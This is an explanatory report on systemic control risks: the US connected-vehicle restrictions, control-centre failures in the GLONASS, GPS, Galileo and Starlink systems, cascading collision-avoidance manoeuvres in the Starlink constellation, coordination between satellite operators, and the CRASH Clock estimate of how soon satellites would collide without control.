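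The Commerce Department can also grant exceptions, and it has not decided them on ownership alone. The Chinese company Geely controls both Volvo and Polestar. The department authorised Volvo in May but refused Polestar, which will stop selling new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026) infers that officials look at how each brand develops and manages its software, and notes that many of Polestar's features are closer to those of Geely's Chinese brands.

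Congress may go further with the Connected Vehicle Security Act, on which four lawmakers announced a deal on 2 December 2026. From the start of 2027, the bill would ban importing, building or selling vehicles in the United States if they were designed or produced mainly in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to National Herald's *US lawmakers agree on bill to ban China-linked vehicles from 2027*. The bill lists remote access and control as one of the reasons. Stumpf, in *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*, reported that the House of Representatives would vote the following week and that the ban would last at least 15 years.

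An earlier version, which a Senate committee approved in July, would have barred makers with Chinese shareholdings of 15 percent or more. That could have excluded Mercedes-Benz. Shaikh reports in *US Could Ban China-Linked Connected Cars as Bipartisan Push Gathers Steam* that negotiators have since tried to spare European brands with passive Chinese shareholders, and that they expect the battery provisions to focus on battery management systems. If so, the bill would cover one of the systems the bureau left out.

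### Objections to judging by origin

Reason's *A Bill To Crack Down on Chinese Cars Could Shut Mercedes-Benz Out* (2026) argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese espionage campaign through cars and that the bill is mainly protectionist. The sponsors' statements partly support the charge of protectionism. In the House Select Committee on China's announcement, *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Representative Debbie Dingell spoke mostly about subsidies, unfair trade and American jobs. The security risk can still be real if the motive is protectionist, but that motive gives lawmakers a reason to ban more than the risk requires.

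Country of origin is also a poor guide to technical weakness. The Yutong and VDL buses differed in age and connectivity as well as nationality, and a Dutch bus with the Yutong's update channel would have given its maker similar access. In Land Line's *Cybersecurity concerns fuel OOIDA’s support for Connected Vehicle bill*, an American truckers' association that supports the ban warns that hackers could disrupt entire fleets through lorries' electronic logging devices. But the association blames minimal security standards and the lack of independent testing, which a ban on foreign parts would not fix.

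A supplier's country of origin does matter when the supplier itself can access the vehicles, because its government could order it to misuse that access. A security audit can find flaws that outsiders might use, but it can't predict such an order. If the supplier must keep the power to send new software, a clean audit of today's software is only a partial safeguard. Excluding the supplier removes this risk. An operator-controlled gate like Ruter's reduces it and also helps protect against outsiders.

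The American rule does not address concentration. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors, the makers in the Manhattan example, can all keep selling cars in the United States. If the ban leaves fewer suppliers of connectivity software, more cars may share the same flaw. A limit on the share of a city's vehicles that one channel can stop would address that risk whatever the supplier's nationality.

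A national standard in China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to Kong (2026) in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*. Remote management can help a maker find and repair defects quickly, but it also increases the number of cars that someone could stop from a distance.

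## Control-centre errors in satellite constellations

Satellite operators have for decades relied on a channel through which a control centre can reach every machine in the fleet, and car makers are now building the same thing. Between 2014 and 2019, the Russian, American and European navigation constellations each failed because of an error at the control end of that channel. The satellites themselves kept working, and no published evidence points to an intruder in any of the three failures.

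### From the control centre to a position on the ground

A navigation satellite broadcasts time signals from its atomic clock, along with a short message that gives its orbit and a correction for its clock. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's own clock is cheap and wrong by some unknown amount b, so each measurement has the form

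measured distance = true distance + c × (b − s),

where c is the speed of light and s is the error of the satellite's clock. The receiver has four unknowns to solve for, its three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. It takes each satellite's position and s from the broadcast message and can't measure either directly.

Monitoring stations on the ground track the satellites' signals. Software at the control centre uses them to work out each satellite's orbit and clock drift, predicts both some way ahead and uploads the result for the satellite to broadcast. Hubert points out in *The July Galileo Outage* that a clock running 3 nanoseconds slow can look just like a satellite one metre further away. The software has to follow the satellite for a while to tell the two apart. GPS operators normally upload new data to each satellite about once a day, while Galileo's may do so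 several times an hour.

### GLONASS, April 2014

At 21:00 UTC on 1 April 2014, every satellite in Russia's GLONASS constellation began broadcasting a wrong orbit. Beutler, Dach and colleagues (2014), in *GLONASS and Multi-GNSS in the IGS*, found errors of up to about 200 kilometres in each coordinate, compared with a few metres normally. The last satellite recovered at about 07:30 the next day.

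The wrong orbits were physically possible. When Beutler and colleagues fitted orbits to the false positions, those orbits obeyed the laws of motion about as well as the correct ones. Most of the error was a rotation of the whole constellation by about half a degree around an axis through the Earth's centre. GLONASS satellites orbit about 25,500 kilometres from that centre, where half a degree is roughly 220 kilometres.

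A rotation error is hard to detect from inside the constellation. If the stated positions of all the satellites rotate together, the measured distances still fit, but the receiver's computed position rotates with them. A half-degree rotation moves a position on the Earth's surface by up to about 55 kilometres. van Diggelen (2014), in slides from the chipmaker Broadcom, shows a GLONASS receiver in Harwich, England, with errors of about 50 kilometres. The real error included more than a rotation, so the fit would not have been perfect, but the remaining discrepancies were tens of metres instead of hundreds of kilometres.

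Beutler and colleagues thought a software update was the probable cause. A later trade-magazine analysis by Beutler, Dach and colleagues, in *The System*, appeared alongside an account by Javad Ashjaee, the head of a receiver company, who had spoken to GLONASS engineers. He said that one engineer had uploaded the wrong software and that nobody could send a correct version until they found the bug 11 hours later. This account is hard to reconcile with the timeline, since two satellites were broadcasting correct orbits again after an hour and seven had recovered by midnight UTC. Others had suggested that each satellite could not recover until it passed over a Russian ground station. Ashjaee denied this, but a rough calculation by Beutler and colleagues showed that every satellite was in view of such a station when it recovered, which is at least consistent with the idea.

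A constellation has enough satellites for receivers to work without one or two of them. That redundancy didn't help here because all the satellites got their orbit data from the same source. Operators had uploaded the wrong data to the satellites at different times, but it took effect on all of them at the same moment. If it had taken effect on one satellite first, that satellite's data would have conflicted with the data from the rest, and receivers could have ignored it.

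Users got little warning, and many learned of the outage when their equipment failed. The Russian monitoring centre's status page showed "failure" and "illegal ephemeris" (an ephemeris is a satellite's orbit data), according to Inside GNSS's *GLONASS Suffers Temporary Systemwide Outage; Multi-GNSS Receiver Overcomes Problem* (2014). But the satellites' signals carried no "unhealthy" flag, and the operators never issued the usual notice. About 60 of some 180 scientific receivers that Beutler and colleagues examined had severe problems. In a network covering Switzerland and neighbouring areas, about 40 percent of the receivers stopped tracking GPS as well, and staff had to reset them by hand the next morning.

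Two weeks later, eight GLONASS satellites malfunctioned for half an hour. GPS Daily reported that the head of the company that builds them blamed someone for entering wrong data during a software update.

### GPS, January 2016

In January 2016, while the US Air Force was removing the oldest GPS satellite, SVN 23, from service, a fault in the ground software produced a wrong value for the offset between GPS's internal time scale and UTC, the world's civil time standard. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, lists 15 satellites, half the constellation, that broadcast the wrong value at some point between 23:26 on 25 January and 13:11 the next day.

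A receiver calculates the offset as

leap seconds + A₀ + A₁ × (current time − reference time),

where A₀ is a small correction and A₁ its rate of drift. Leap seconds are the whole-second adjustments that keep UTC in step with the Earth's rotation. A₀ is normally a few nanoseconds, and the reference time lies up to about three days ahead. In the faulty data A₀ was −13.7 microseconds, and the reference time was 11 May 2014, 625 days in the past. Over 625 days even the tiny drift term added back 0.7 microseconds, so receivers that applied the whole formula were wrong by 13.0 microseconds and those that ignored the drift by 13.7.

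A 13-microsecond error in one satellite's clock correction would have made receivers misjudge their distance from that satellite by 3.9 kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. Positions stayed correct because receivers calculate them in GPS time and use the affected offset only to convert the result to civil time. A driver's navigation screen would have shown the right street, with a clock error too small to notice.

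The error did affect equipment that uses GPS as a precise clock. The system's published standard is an error of no more than 40 nanoseconds 95 percent of the time, and 13 microseconds is 325 times that limit. In *GPS Glitch Caused Outages, Fueled Arguments for Backup*, Divis (2016) reported alarms across Europe and an unknown number of outages, some of which disrupted features of critical infrastructure.

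Unlike in the GLONASS failure, every user always had at least one satellite in view with correct data, according to Kovach and colleagues, who checked the whole globe at 30-second intervals. The official specification gives each set of offset data a validity period of six days, so the faulty set had expired in May 2014. Receivers that checked the date rejected the set, but many didn't check it, and the specification contained no explicit rule for choosing between satellites that sent conflicting data.

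The operators learned of the fault only when users reported it. GPS World's *Air Force determines cause of GPS timing issue* reports that they confirmed the problem at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after the first faulty broadcast and three minutes after the last of the 15 satellites began transmitting the error. They stopped uploading, found the cause and then sent correct data to all 15 in about an hour and a half, roughly eight times the usual pace. Because they routinely uploaded to satellites one after another, half the fleet still had good data when the complaints arrived. Without those complaints, the rest would probably have received the faulty data within the day.

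Kovach and colleagues also found that the incident did not breach the official accuracy standard, even for receivers that used the bad data. The standard allows errors to exceed the limit for 5 percent of a 30-day period, or 36 hours, and this error lasted at most 13.5 hours. A monthly average of this kind, like crash rates for robotaxis, barely reflects a failure that affects many users at once.

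### Galileo, July 2019

Galileo, the European Union's constellation, failed because its ground segment lost the ability to generate navigation messages at 00:50 UTC on 11 July 2019. The satellites continued to broadcast the last data they had, which grew less accurate as it aged. According to the European GNSS Service Centre, users should not treat a signal as healthy once its data is more than four hours old. The service was out for six days.

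Galileo has two control centres, at Fucino in Italy and Oberpfaffenhofen in Germany. Engineers were upgrading them in sequence that July, and the usual redundancy between them was unavailable. *Lessons Learned from the Galileo programme*, a set of slides by the European Space Agency (ESA), lists three events in quick succession. Someone mishandled temporary equipment installed for the upgrade, a device that helps establish Galileo's reference time developed a fault, and that device was in an unusual configuration. ESA calls these events independent and says that any one or two of them alone would not have interrupted the service.

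The three events were not fully "independent". The upgrade was the reason for the temporary equipment and had also weakened the backup, and it may have led to the unusual configuration too. As an invented example, suppose each event has a one in 100 chance of happening in an ordinary week. If they were independent, all three would coincide about once in 19,000 years. If an upgrade raises the chances of mishandling and of an unusual configuration to one in five each, the chance of all three that week rises from one in a million to one in 2,500. Doing the upgrade while the second centre was fully available would have been a better safeguard than relying on the events not to coincide.

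ESA tried to switch to redundant equipment but failed because of the configuration and the way the fault had spread. Engineers then had to analyse system logs to understand what had happened. By that time the orbit and clock estimates were too old for a quick restart, and the software had to separate orbit errors from clock errors almost from scratch. Hubert argues that a live second centre would have been a good place to restart from, since its estimates would presumably still have been current. ESA had also designed the system to restart slowly to avoid broadcasting poor data.

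Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* quotes a European commentator who complained that the first official notice appeared 14 hours after the event and gave no cause or estimated recovery time. An industry executive told the magazine that the satellites' health flags showed no problem until the very end. Smartphone users may not have noticed anything, because their phones also use GPS and other constellations.

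The European Commission set up an independent inquiry board but published only a summary of its results, so outsiders can't tell which organisation made which decision. A resolution by the European Parliament (2021) records that the board confirmed the three events and traced them to how Galileo was organised and managed, to human factors, and to a complex, non-standard system configuration. One of the board's ten recommendations was to give more autonomy to the EU agency that runs the service, according to Agence Europe's *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board*. Spaceopal, Galileo's operating company, wrote in *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) that the investigation had not held it responsible. A senior Commission official had reportedly blamed one person's mistake, which the board's findings contradict.

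Galileo's positioning service was available 81 percent of the time in July, above the monthly target of 77 percent, despite a six-day outage. Galileo missed the stricter target for timing. ESA said in 2024 that nothing comparable had happened since, and that a large ground upgrade that April had not interrupted the service.

Galileo had a shorter outage earlier, in November 2018. A timing facility on the ground rebooted with its clock set to 1994, and when operators switched to the backup facility, the same error occurred there. The cause was a number that had grown too large for the software to store.

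### Starlink, July 2025

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide at about 19:00 UTC on 24 July 2025. It had roughly 8,000 satellites at the time and, according to Daily Maverick (2025), more than 6 million customers in about 140 countries. Malik, in *Starlink suffers rare global outage as software failure disrupts services worldwide*, cites measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks that show connectivity falling to 16 percent of normal. Most of the service returned after two and a half hours.

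Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, attributed the outage to the "failure of key internal software services that operate the core network" and promised to find the root cause. SpaceX does not appear to have published it. Outside measurements by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes are compatible with his account. Its *Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025) describes signs of a failure in the centralised control plane, the part of a network that decides how traffic should travel. Recovery was uneven. Kentik, another monitoring company, saw the internet route of one provider that connects through a Starlink gateway disappear at 19:18 UTC and return at 20:02, long before most customers were back online.

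Thousands of satellites can stand in for one another, but they all depend on the core network. A customer's dish also needs instructions from the control centre. *Demystifying Starlink Network Performance under Vehicular Mobility with Dynamic Beam Switching* (2026) lists failure to receive satellite orbit data from the central controller among the reasons a dish may log for an outage. A dish can therefore be offline even with a clear view of several working satellites. It isn't public whether this dependence played a part in the July outage.

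Published accounts also don't establish whether SpaceX could still command its satellites during the outage, though none suggests that it couldn't. Engadget's *Starlink outage* (2025) reported that the satellites were not at fault, but that is the outlet's interpretation of Nicolls's statement, which does not mention the satellites. Their collision avoidance runs partly on board, so an outage for customers does not necessarily leave the satellites drifting unattended.

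### Checks before upload

Kovach and colleagues recommend checking each upload after the software prepares it and before anyone sends it to a satellite. Simple checks would have caught both the GPS and the GLONASS errors. The GPS upload had two plainly wrong values, a reference date almost two years in the past and a correction that jumped from a few nanoseconds to 13,000. The GLONASS orbits differed by up to 200 kilometres from predictions based on the previous day's data.

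A check that tested only whether each GLONASS orbit obeyed the laws of motion would have missed the error. The check should also use different software and, where possible, different data, because a program that reads the same wrong input may approve the result. Operators need a way to approve genuine jumps, such as when a satellite has fired its thrusters, but people who routinely approve exceptions may also approve a real error.

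Operators can limit the damage from errors the checks miss by activating new data on one satellite and monitoring its signal before activating the rest. The GPS routine was somewhat similar, but nobody at the control centre noticed the result for more than eight hours. Kovach and colleagues therefore also ask for better monitoring.

Galileo had nothing to upload, so an upload check would not have helped. A constellation can keep working for longer without new uploads if its satellites hold predictions that remain usable for days or weeks. GPS has an "extended operations" mode that does this with reduced accuracy, and as of 2016 the full constellation had never needed it.

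### Cross-checks by receivers

A receiver needs four satellites to compute its position and can use any others to check the result. With five, it can detect that one measurement doesn't fit the others, and with six it can usually work out which satellite is wrong and ignore it. Timing receivers use a similar method, which the timing company Chronos Technology credited in 2016 slides with reducing the effect of the GPS error.

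This method works well against a single bad satellite, the fault its classic versions assume, but badly when a control centre gives every satellite the same error, because their signals are then consistent with each other. Using several constellations helps because each has its own control centre, software and staff. On the night of the GLONASS failure, some receivers that combined GLONASS and GPS detected that the two systems disagreed, discarded GLONASS and carried on with GPS. With only two constellations, a receiver can detect a disagreement but needs a third, or some other evidence, to identify which one is wrong.

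That evidence can come from orbit predictions that don't depend on the broadcast messages. The International GNSS Service, a federation of more than 200 agencies that tracks navigation satellites, computes its own orbits, and its main products were almost unaffected in April 2014. Beutler and colleagues proposed using its predictions to check every constellation's broadcasts in real time. For timing, the evidence can also come from eLoran, a ground-based radio system that the GPS error did not affect. Divis noted that Europe had switched off most of its Loran transmitters less than a month before the error.

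A receiver that uses an additional constellation can also be disrupted by that constellation's faults, as happened to the Swiss receivers that lost GPS because of wrong GLONASS data. Beutler and colleagues recommend that receivers compute a separate position from each constellation before combining them, so that a fault in one is easier to spot. This somewhat reduces coverage in narrow streets, where a receiver may see only three satellites from each of two constellations, which is too few to compute a position from either alone but enough when all six are used together.

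## Automated collision avoidance in the Starlink constellation

SpaceX's Starlink satellites carry software that can plan and carry out a burn to avoid a collision without a person approving it, whereas a navigation satellite broadcasts whatever orbit data its control centre last uploaded. Pultarova (2026) reported in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* that Starlink made up more than 10,000 of the about 16,000 working satellites in orbit in June 2026.

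Thousands of Starlink satellites share a narrow band of altitudes and follow the same avoidance rule, so one satellite's avoidance manoeuvre can create a problem for those nearby. They also pass spacecraft whose operators use other rules and may not disclose their plans.

### From tracking data to a dodge

A Starlink satellite gets its position from GPS, while radars and telescopes on the ground track debris and other operators' spacecraft. Software projects their paths forward to find close approaches, called conjunctions. The US military runs this screening every eight hours and distributes the results through a website called Space-Track. If a Starlink satellite is predicted to pass close to another object, it receives that object's expected path and the uncertainty in that prediction.

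The avoidance software calculates the probability of a collision. If it exceeds a threshold, the satellite usually changes its speed slightly so that it reaches the point where the paths cross a little earlier or later. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that this typically changes the satellite's altitude by 0.2 to 1 kilometre. The new path also needs checking, because ESA's *Automating collision avoidance* warns that a manoeuvre can bring a spacecraft closer to the object or into the way of another one. SpaceX publishes updated paths for its satellites every hour so that other operators can plan around them.

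SpaceX told the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the constellation, in a 1 July filing that its threshold for avoidance maneuvers is a collision probability of 3 in 10 million (SpaceX, 2026). The industry standard is 1 in 10,000, more than 300 times higher. SpaceX also applies criteria based on the predicted miss distance.

A simplified formula shows roughly what these thresholds mean in metres. Suppose two objects touch if their centres come within a distance R, their predicted miss distance is d, and the prediction has a typical error σ. As long as σ is much larger than R, the probability of collision is about

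(R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

With R at 10 metres and σ at 100 metres, an operator using the industry threshold moves its satellite if the predicted miss is below about 280 metres, and SpaceX moves if it is below about 440 metres. For a badly tracked object, σ might be a kilometre. SpaceX's threshold then requires a manoeuvre for any predicted miss under 3.2 kilometres, which includes about 50 times as many passes. The industry threshold never requires a manoeuvre in this case, even for a predicted direct hit, because the calculated probability can't exceed 1 in 20,000.

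A sensitive threshold therefore protects against badly tracked objects but causes many unnecessary maneuvers. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that satellites are "frequently dodging ghosts" and wasting fuel. In the example, better tracking would eliminate most of these maneuvers with no need to raise the threshold.

In the six months to the end of May 2026, SpaceX's first-generation satellites made 65,137 avoidance manoeuvres, a yearly rate of about 36 per satellite, and its second-generation satellites made 142,015, a yearly rate of about 46. The total of 207,152 was up from 148,696 in the previous six months. Longer comparisons are less reliable because SpaceX lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during the six months to May 2025, as de Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers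 between December and May*. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 144,404 manoeuvres for that period, up from 50,666 in the previous six months.

### Missed dodges and leftover risk

SpaceX must also report each case in which a satellite failed to reduce a collision risk as intended. It listed 22 such cases for the latest period, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. In 19, the prediction for the other object was poor or came too late. In the other three, the warning did not arrive in time because Space-Track was temporarily down. A longer outage would leave the whole fleet, and other operators' satellites, relying on increasingly outdated predictions.

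Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, estimates that a successful avoidance manoeuvre still leaves a collision risk of about one in a million. He expects Starlink's lifetime total to reach a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. If both figures held and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one collision would be 63 percent. That is probably too pessimistic for the current system, since a risk of one in a million is above SpaceX's threshold and should trigger another manoeuvre. If each manoeuvre left a risk of one in 10 million, the chance would be about 10 percent. Lewis is still right that risks negligible for a single satellite can become significant across the fleet.

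### How one dodge can cause another

Satellites in the same shell, a group at one altitude and orbital tilt, normally keep fixed distances from each other. Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing argue that a satellite disturbs this spacing when it slows down to avoid debris, because it closes the gap to a neighbour. The neighbour's software detects a new risk and moves that satellite too, which closes the next gap. The researchers compare this to a phantom traffic jam, in which one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and cars further back stop for no visible reason.

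Their model treats the satellites as a chain. Each satellite changes its speed at a rate given by

α₁ × (change in the gap ahead) − α₂ × (change in its own speed) + α₃ × (change in the speed of the satellite ahead),

where every change is measured from the normal, evenly spaced state. With all three coefficients positive and α₂ larger than α₃, a disturbance dies out along a chain of any length only if

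α₂² − α₃² − 2α₁ ≥ 0.

A satellite with a cautious avoidance rule reacts strongly to a shrinking gap, so its α₁ is large, and a large α₁ violates this condition. A rule that is safe for one satellite can therefore destabilize a crowded shell. If each satellite moves 10 percent more than the one before it, the disturbance is almost seven times as large after 20 steps. If each moves 10 percent less, the disturbance shrinks to about an eighth of its original size, but every gap along the way narrows, so the operator would have to start with wider gaps and fit fewer satellites into the shell.

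Cascades of this kind can happen without a fault in any satellite. The CRASH Clock measures a different problem, a complete halt in collision avoidance.

### Evidence from Starlink's orbits

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on about 14 billion position records that SpaceX had published, one per satellite per minute between December 2022 and January 2024. They combined these with coarser public orbits for other objects and nearly 17 million conjunction reports. They first looked for Starlink satellites that faced a collision risk of at least 1 in 100,000 from an object outside the constellation and then strayed at least a kilometre from their predicted orbit. They then checked whether the gap to a neighbour had shrunk and whether the neighbour had later slowed to widen it. If so, they counted a cascaded manoeuvre and repeated the check on the next neighbour.

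By this method, avoiding one outside object set off between 1 and 41 further manoeuvres inside the constellation. In June 2023, a close approach by TROPICS-07, a small NASA satellite, started a chain of 22 manoeuvres. A piece of debris from Cosmos 1408, a satellite Russia destroyed in a 2021 weapons test, started a chain of 27. The number of internal manoeuvres in the first-generation constellation also kept rising in the second half of 2023, although the number of satellites hardly changed. The response Chen and colleagues inferred from the data consistently violated their stability condition.

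The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is less certain. Outsiders can't see why a satellite fired its thrusters. Satellites in low orbit regularly fire them to make up for drag, so a search for neighbours that slowed down after a gap shrank will pick up some coincidences. Also, 97 percent of the cascaded manoeuvres were between satellites in different orbital planes, close to where their paths cross, and a chain of satellites following each other is only a loose model of that. Chen and colleagues also give 81.4 percent both as the cascaded share of manoeuvres between Starlink satellites and as the cascaded share of all manoeuvres, which can both be true only if Starlink satellites hardly ever manoeuvred to avoid anything else.

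SpaceX's latest filing doesn't settle whether Starlink satellites often dodge each other. The ten objects it lists as dodged most often all belong to other operators, but they account for less than 7 percent of the manoeuvres. Even if Starlink satellites often dodged each other, those manoeuvres would be spread across thousands of satellites, so no single one would be likely to make the list.

Chen and colleagues' estimate that cascades wasted almost 80 percent of the network's lifetime is also open to doubt. It assumes that each satellite has to leave orbit after 350 manoeuvres. At the current rate, a second-generation satellite would take more than seven years to make that many, and SpaceX's filing shows that it removes many satellites within five. However, SpaceX's threshold is now about 33 times more sensitive than the one used in the study. If the satellites apply it to each other, cascades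 have become more likely under the study's model.

### Changing the rule or the orbits

Chen and colleagues propose that each satellite respond to the gap behind it as well as the gap ahead. The software would run its existing rule once for each neighbour and combine the two results. Each avoidance manoeuvre would then affect both neighbours slightly, and the disturbance would fade as it spread. When they emulated a year of outside collision risks with this rule, extra manoeuvres fell by about 80 percent, though this remains to be shown in orbit. The rule would need no central controller, which might not be able to reach every satellite in time.

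Another remedy is to stop the orbits from crossing. In the usual design, satellites in different planes fly at the same altitude, so their paths intersect and only timing keeps them from colliding. Reiland, Rosengren and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing and Minimizing Collisions in Satellite Mega-Constellations*, simulated the planned Starlink and OneWeb constellations with each plane in its own layer, 600 metres from the next. They chose orbits whose altitude varies as little as possible under the pull of the Moon, the Sun and Earth's uneven gravity field. This significantly reduced the risk of collisions within each constellation and required only tiny changes to the orbits.

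Separate layers would address the crossings where Chen and colleagues found nearly all the cascaded manoeuvres, but a dodge of up to a kilometre could still carry a satellite into the next layer. Fifty layers would also take up about 30 kilometres of altitude. Lewis recommends separating whole constellations in the same way, but acknowledges that the first company to occupy an altitude would then shut out everybody else.

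SpaceX is lowering nearly half its active fleet to an altitude where denser air will drag dead satellites down sooner. In January 2026 it announced that it would move about 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 kilometres during the year, according to SatNews' *Starlink initiates orbital lowering of 4,400 satellites to mitigate debris risks* (2026). The month before, one of its satellites had suffered an anomaly, lost contact and shed some debris, as Reuters reported in *Starlink plans to lower satellite orbit to enhance safety in 2026* (2026). SpaceX estimates that a dead satellite would take more than four years to fall from the higher orbit, and that the move will cut that time by more than 80 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Starlink to lower satellite orbit to increase space safety*.

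The lower orbits limit how long a failed satellite stays dangerous. They don't reduce the risk of cascades, which could rise if SpaceX packs its satellites more tightly there.

### ESA's Aeolus manoeuvre, September 2019

An operator can change the collision avoidance rule for its own satellites, but it has to negotiate with other operators. On 2 September 2019, ESA moved its Earth observation satellite Aeolus out of the way of Starlink 44, the first time the agency had manoeuvred to avoid a satellite in a large constellation, according to ESA (2019).

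*SOS SOS SOS* (2019), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives a timeline of the collision risk between ESA's Aeolus satellite and a SpaceX satellite. ESA contacted SpaceX on Wednesday 28 August, and SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite. By Thursday evening the collision probability had passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000. ESA decided on Sunday to move Aeolus, which fired its thrusters three times on Monday morning, about 45 minutes before the predicted encounter.

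In a statement carried by SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, SpaceX explained why it did not act. When it last exchanged emails with ESA, the probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and both thought a manoeuvre unnecessary. The probability later rose to about 1 in 590, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept the on-call operator from seeing the later messages.

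ESA could act safely because SpaceX had said it would not move its satellite. If SpaceX had read the later messages and decided to manoeuvre too, the two teams would have had to coordinate. Holger Krag, ESA's head of space safety, called negotiation by email "archaic" and said that without traffic rules everything depended on the operators' pragmatism.

### Why two dodges can cancel out

Suppose one satellite is due to pass a height d₀ above another. If the upper satellite climbs by a and the lower one by b, they will pass at a distance of

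d₀ + a − b.

Two satellites heading for a direct hit gain nothing by making the same manoeuvre. If only one climbs 500 metres, they miss by 500 metres, but if both do, they still collide. If each chose at random whether to climb or descend, they would move in the same direction half the time, whereas if both ran identical software that always climbed, they would do so every time.

An uncoordinated move can also turn a safe pass into a dangerous one. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a case from late 2025 in which a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from another company's satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred and cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. The other company was not sharing its satellite's planned path. SpaceX says its tracking detected the change and the Starlink satellite planned a dodge within an hour. A second unannounced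 manoeuvre could have undone that dodge.

### A new Chinese launch, December 2025

SpaceX's Michael Nicolls said that one of nine satellites from a Chinese launch had passed 200 metres from Starlink-6079 that December, and that as far as he knew nobody had coordinated with other operators (China in Space, *SpaceX Alleges Close Approach of China-Launched Satellite to Starlink Constellation*). In his newsletter, Jonathan's Space Report, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell dates the encounter to about 03:30 UTC on 12 December. He tentatively identifies the object as UAE-813, a satellite for the United Arab Emirates' space agency, and notes that US tracking data were not available in time.

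heise online's *Dangerously Close* reports that the launch company, CAS Space, denied responsibility, saying it had followed the prescribed procedure and that the satellite's operator was already in charge by then.

Both companies may be right. The required launch screening covers only a limited period, and SpaceX says that between one day and several weeks can then pass before the US military catalogues new satellites and screens them for conjunctions. This encounter fell into that gap, about two days after launch. Three of the 22 avoidance manoeuvres that SpaceX missed involved satellites from this launch. It seems likely that Starlink-6079 was one of those satellites, and if so, the 200-metre separation was due to chance.

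SpaceX reduces this risk in its own launches by releasing satellites at about 300 kilometres, where there is little traffic, and submitting their predicted paths as soon as it can. Not every operator can release satellites that low, but most could share predicted paths sooner.

### Agreeing who moves

No right-of-way rule settles in advance which satellite should move to avoid a collision. According to NASA, SpaceX usually takes responsibility for moving if the other operator shares its satellite's planned path. SpaceX reports that, outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest half-year. This custom works if the other operator is willing to keep its satellite on the planned path, but it fails if two constellations both assume that they should move. That becomes more likely as Amazon and Chinese companies launch their own fleets.

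SpaceX often agrees with operators whose satellites pass through its shells to divide responsibility by time. The other operator may manoeuvre while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over closer to it. SpaceX then still has a chance to act if the other operator moves too little or not at all. The two manoeuvres are also unlikely to cancel out, as long as SpaceX learns of the first before planning the second.

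SpaceX and NASA have also designed a screening service in which an operator can formally accept responsibility for a conjunction, and NASA's Starling satellites have tested it. ESA has proposed automated coordination too. Sgobba wants regulators to license a constellation only after receiving a forecast of how many avoidance manoeuvres it will need. The forecast would show whether the satellites carry enough fuel for those manoeuvres, but it would not decide who moves.

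All these arrangements depend on up-to-date data. SpaceX's Stargaze service collects observations from nearly 30,000 star trackers, the small cameras that Starlink satellites use to determine their orientation. The cameras detect about 30 million passes by other objects a day, and Stargaze issues warnings within minutes instead of hours. SatNews (2026) reported that SpaceX opened the service on 25 August 2026, free of charge, to outside operators that submit their own planned paths.

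Better tracking should reduce unnecessary avoidance maneuvers, and shared plans should prevent some conflicting ones. But if most operators come to rely on Stargaze, an error in it could misdirect several fleets at once. A second source, such as the US government's own tracking, would be a useful check even if it were slower, as long as operators compare the two before acting and have agreed what to do when they differ.

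## The CRASH Clock: how soon satellites would collide without control

The last collision between two intact satellites was in 2009, when Iridium 33 hit the defunct Cosmos 2251 770 kilometres above the Earth. Lawler (2026), in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions*, notes that nearly 20 times as many satellites are in orbit today, and attributes the lack of such collisions since then to careful constellation design, constant manoeuvring and some luck. This record, like a robotaxi company's crash rate, only covers periods when control was working.

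*An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025) presents the CRASH Clock, short for Collision Realization And Significant Harm. If every satellite stopped manoeuvring and could no longer control its orientation, the clock gives the expected time until two objects in low orbit pass close enough that they could collide. The paper calculates 5.5 days for June 2025, compared with 164 days for January 2018. The clock doesn't estimate how likely such a loss of control is.

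### Satellites as a gas

The calculation treats satellites like the molecules of a gas, which move at random and collide at a rate that depends on their density, size and speed. It gives each satellite an imaginary disc of area A in front of it and counts any other satellite whose centre passes through the disc as a possible collision. At a relative speed v, the disc sweeps through a volume of A × v every second. If each cubic kilometre contains n satellites on average, then on average n × A × v satellites pass through the disc per second.

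To get the rate for all satellites, multiply this by the number of satellites in the region and halve the result, because each encounter involves two of them. Density varies with altitude, so the full formula adds up the contributions from every part of low orbit:

rate = ½ ∫ n² × A × v dV.

The clock is 1 divided by this rate. Thiele and colleagues split low orbit into layers one kilometre thick and count the catalogued objects in each. They calculate separate rates for encounters among satellites, rocket bodies and debris, then add them. The relative speed ranges from zero for two satellites flying the same way to twice the orbital speed for two meeting head-on. Its average over randomly oriented orbits is four-thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 kilometres per second at an altitude of 550 kilometres.

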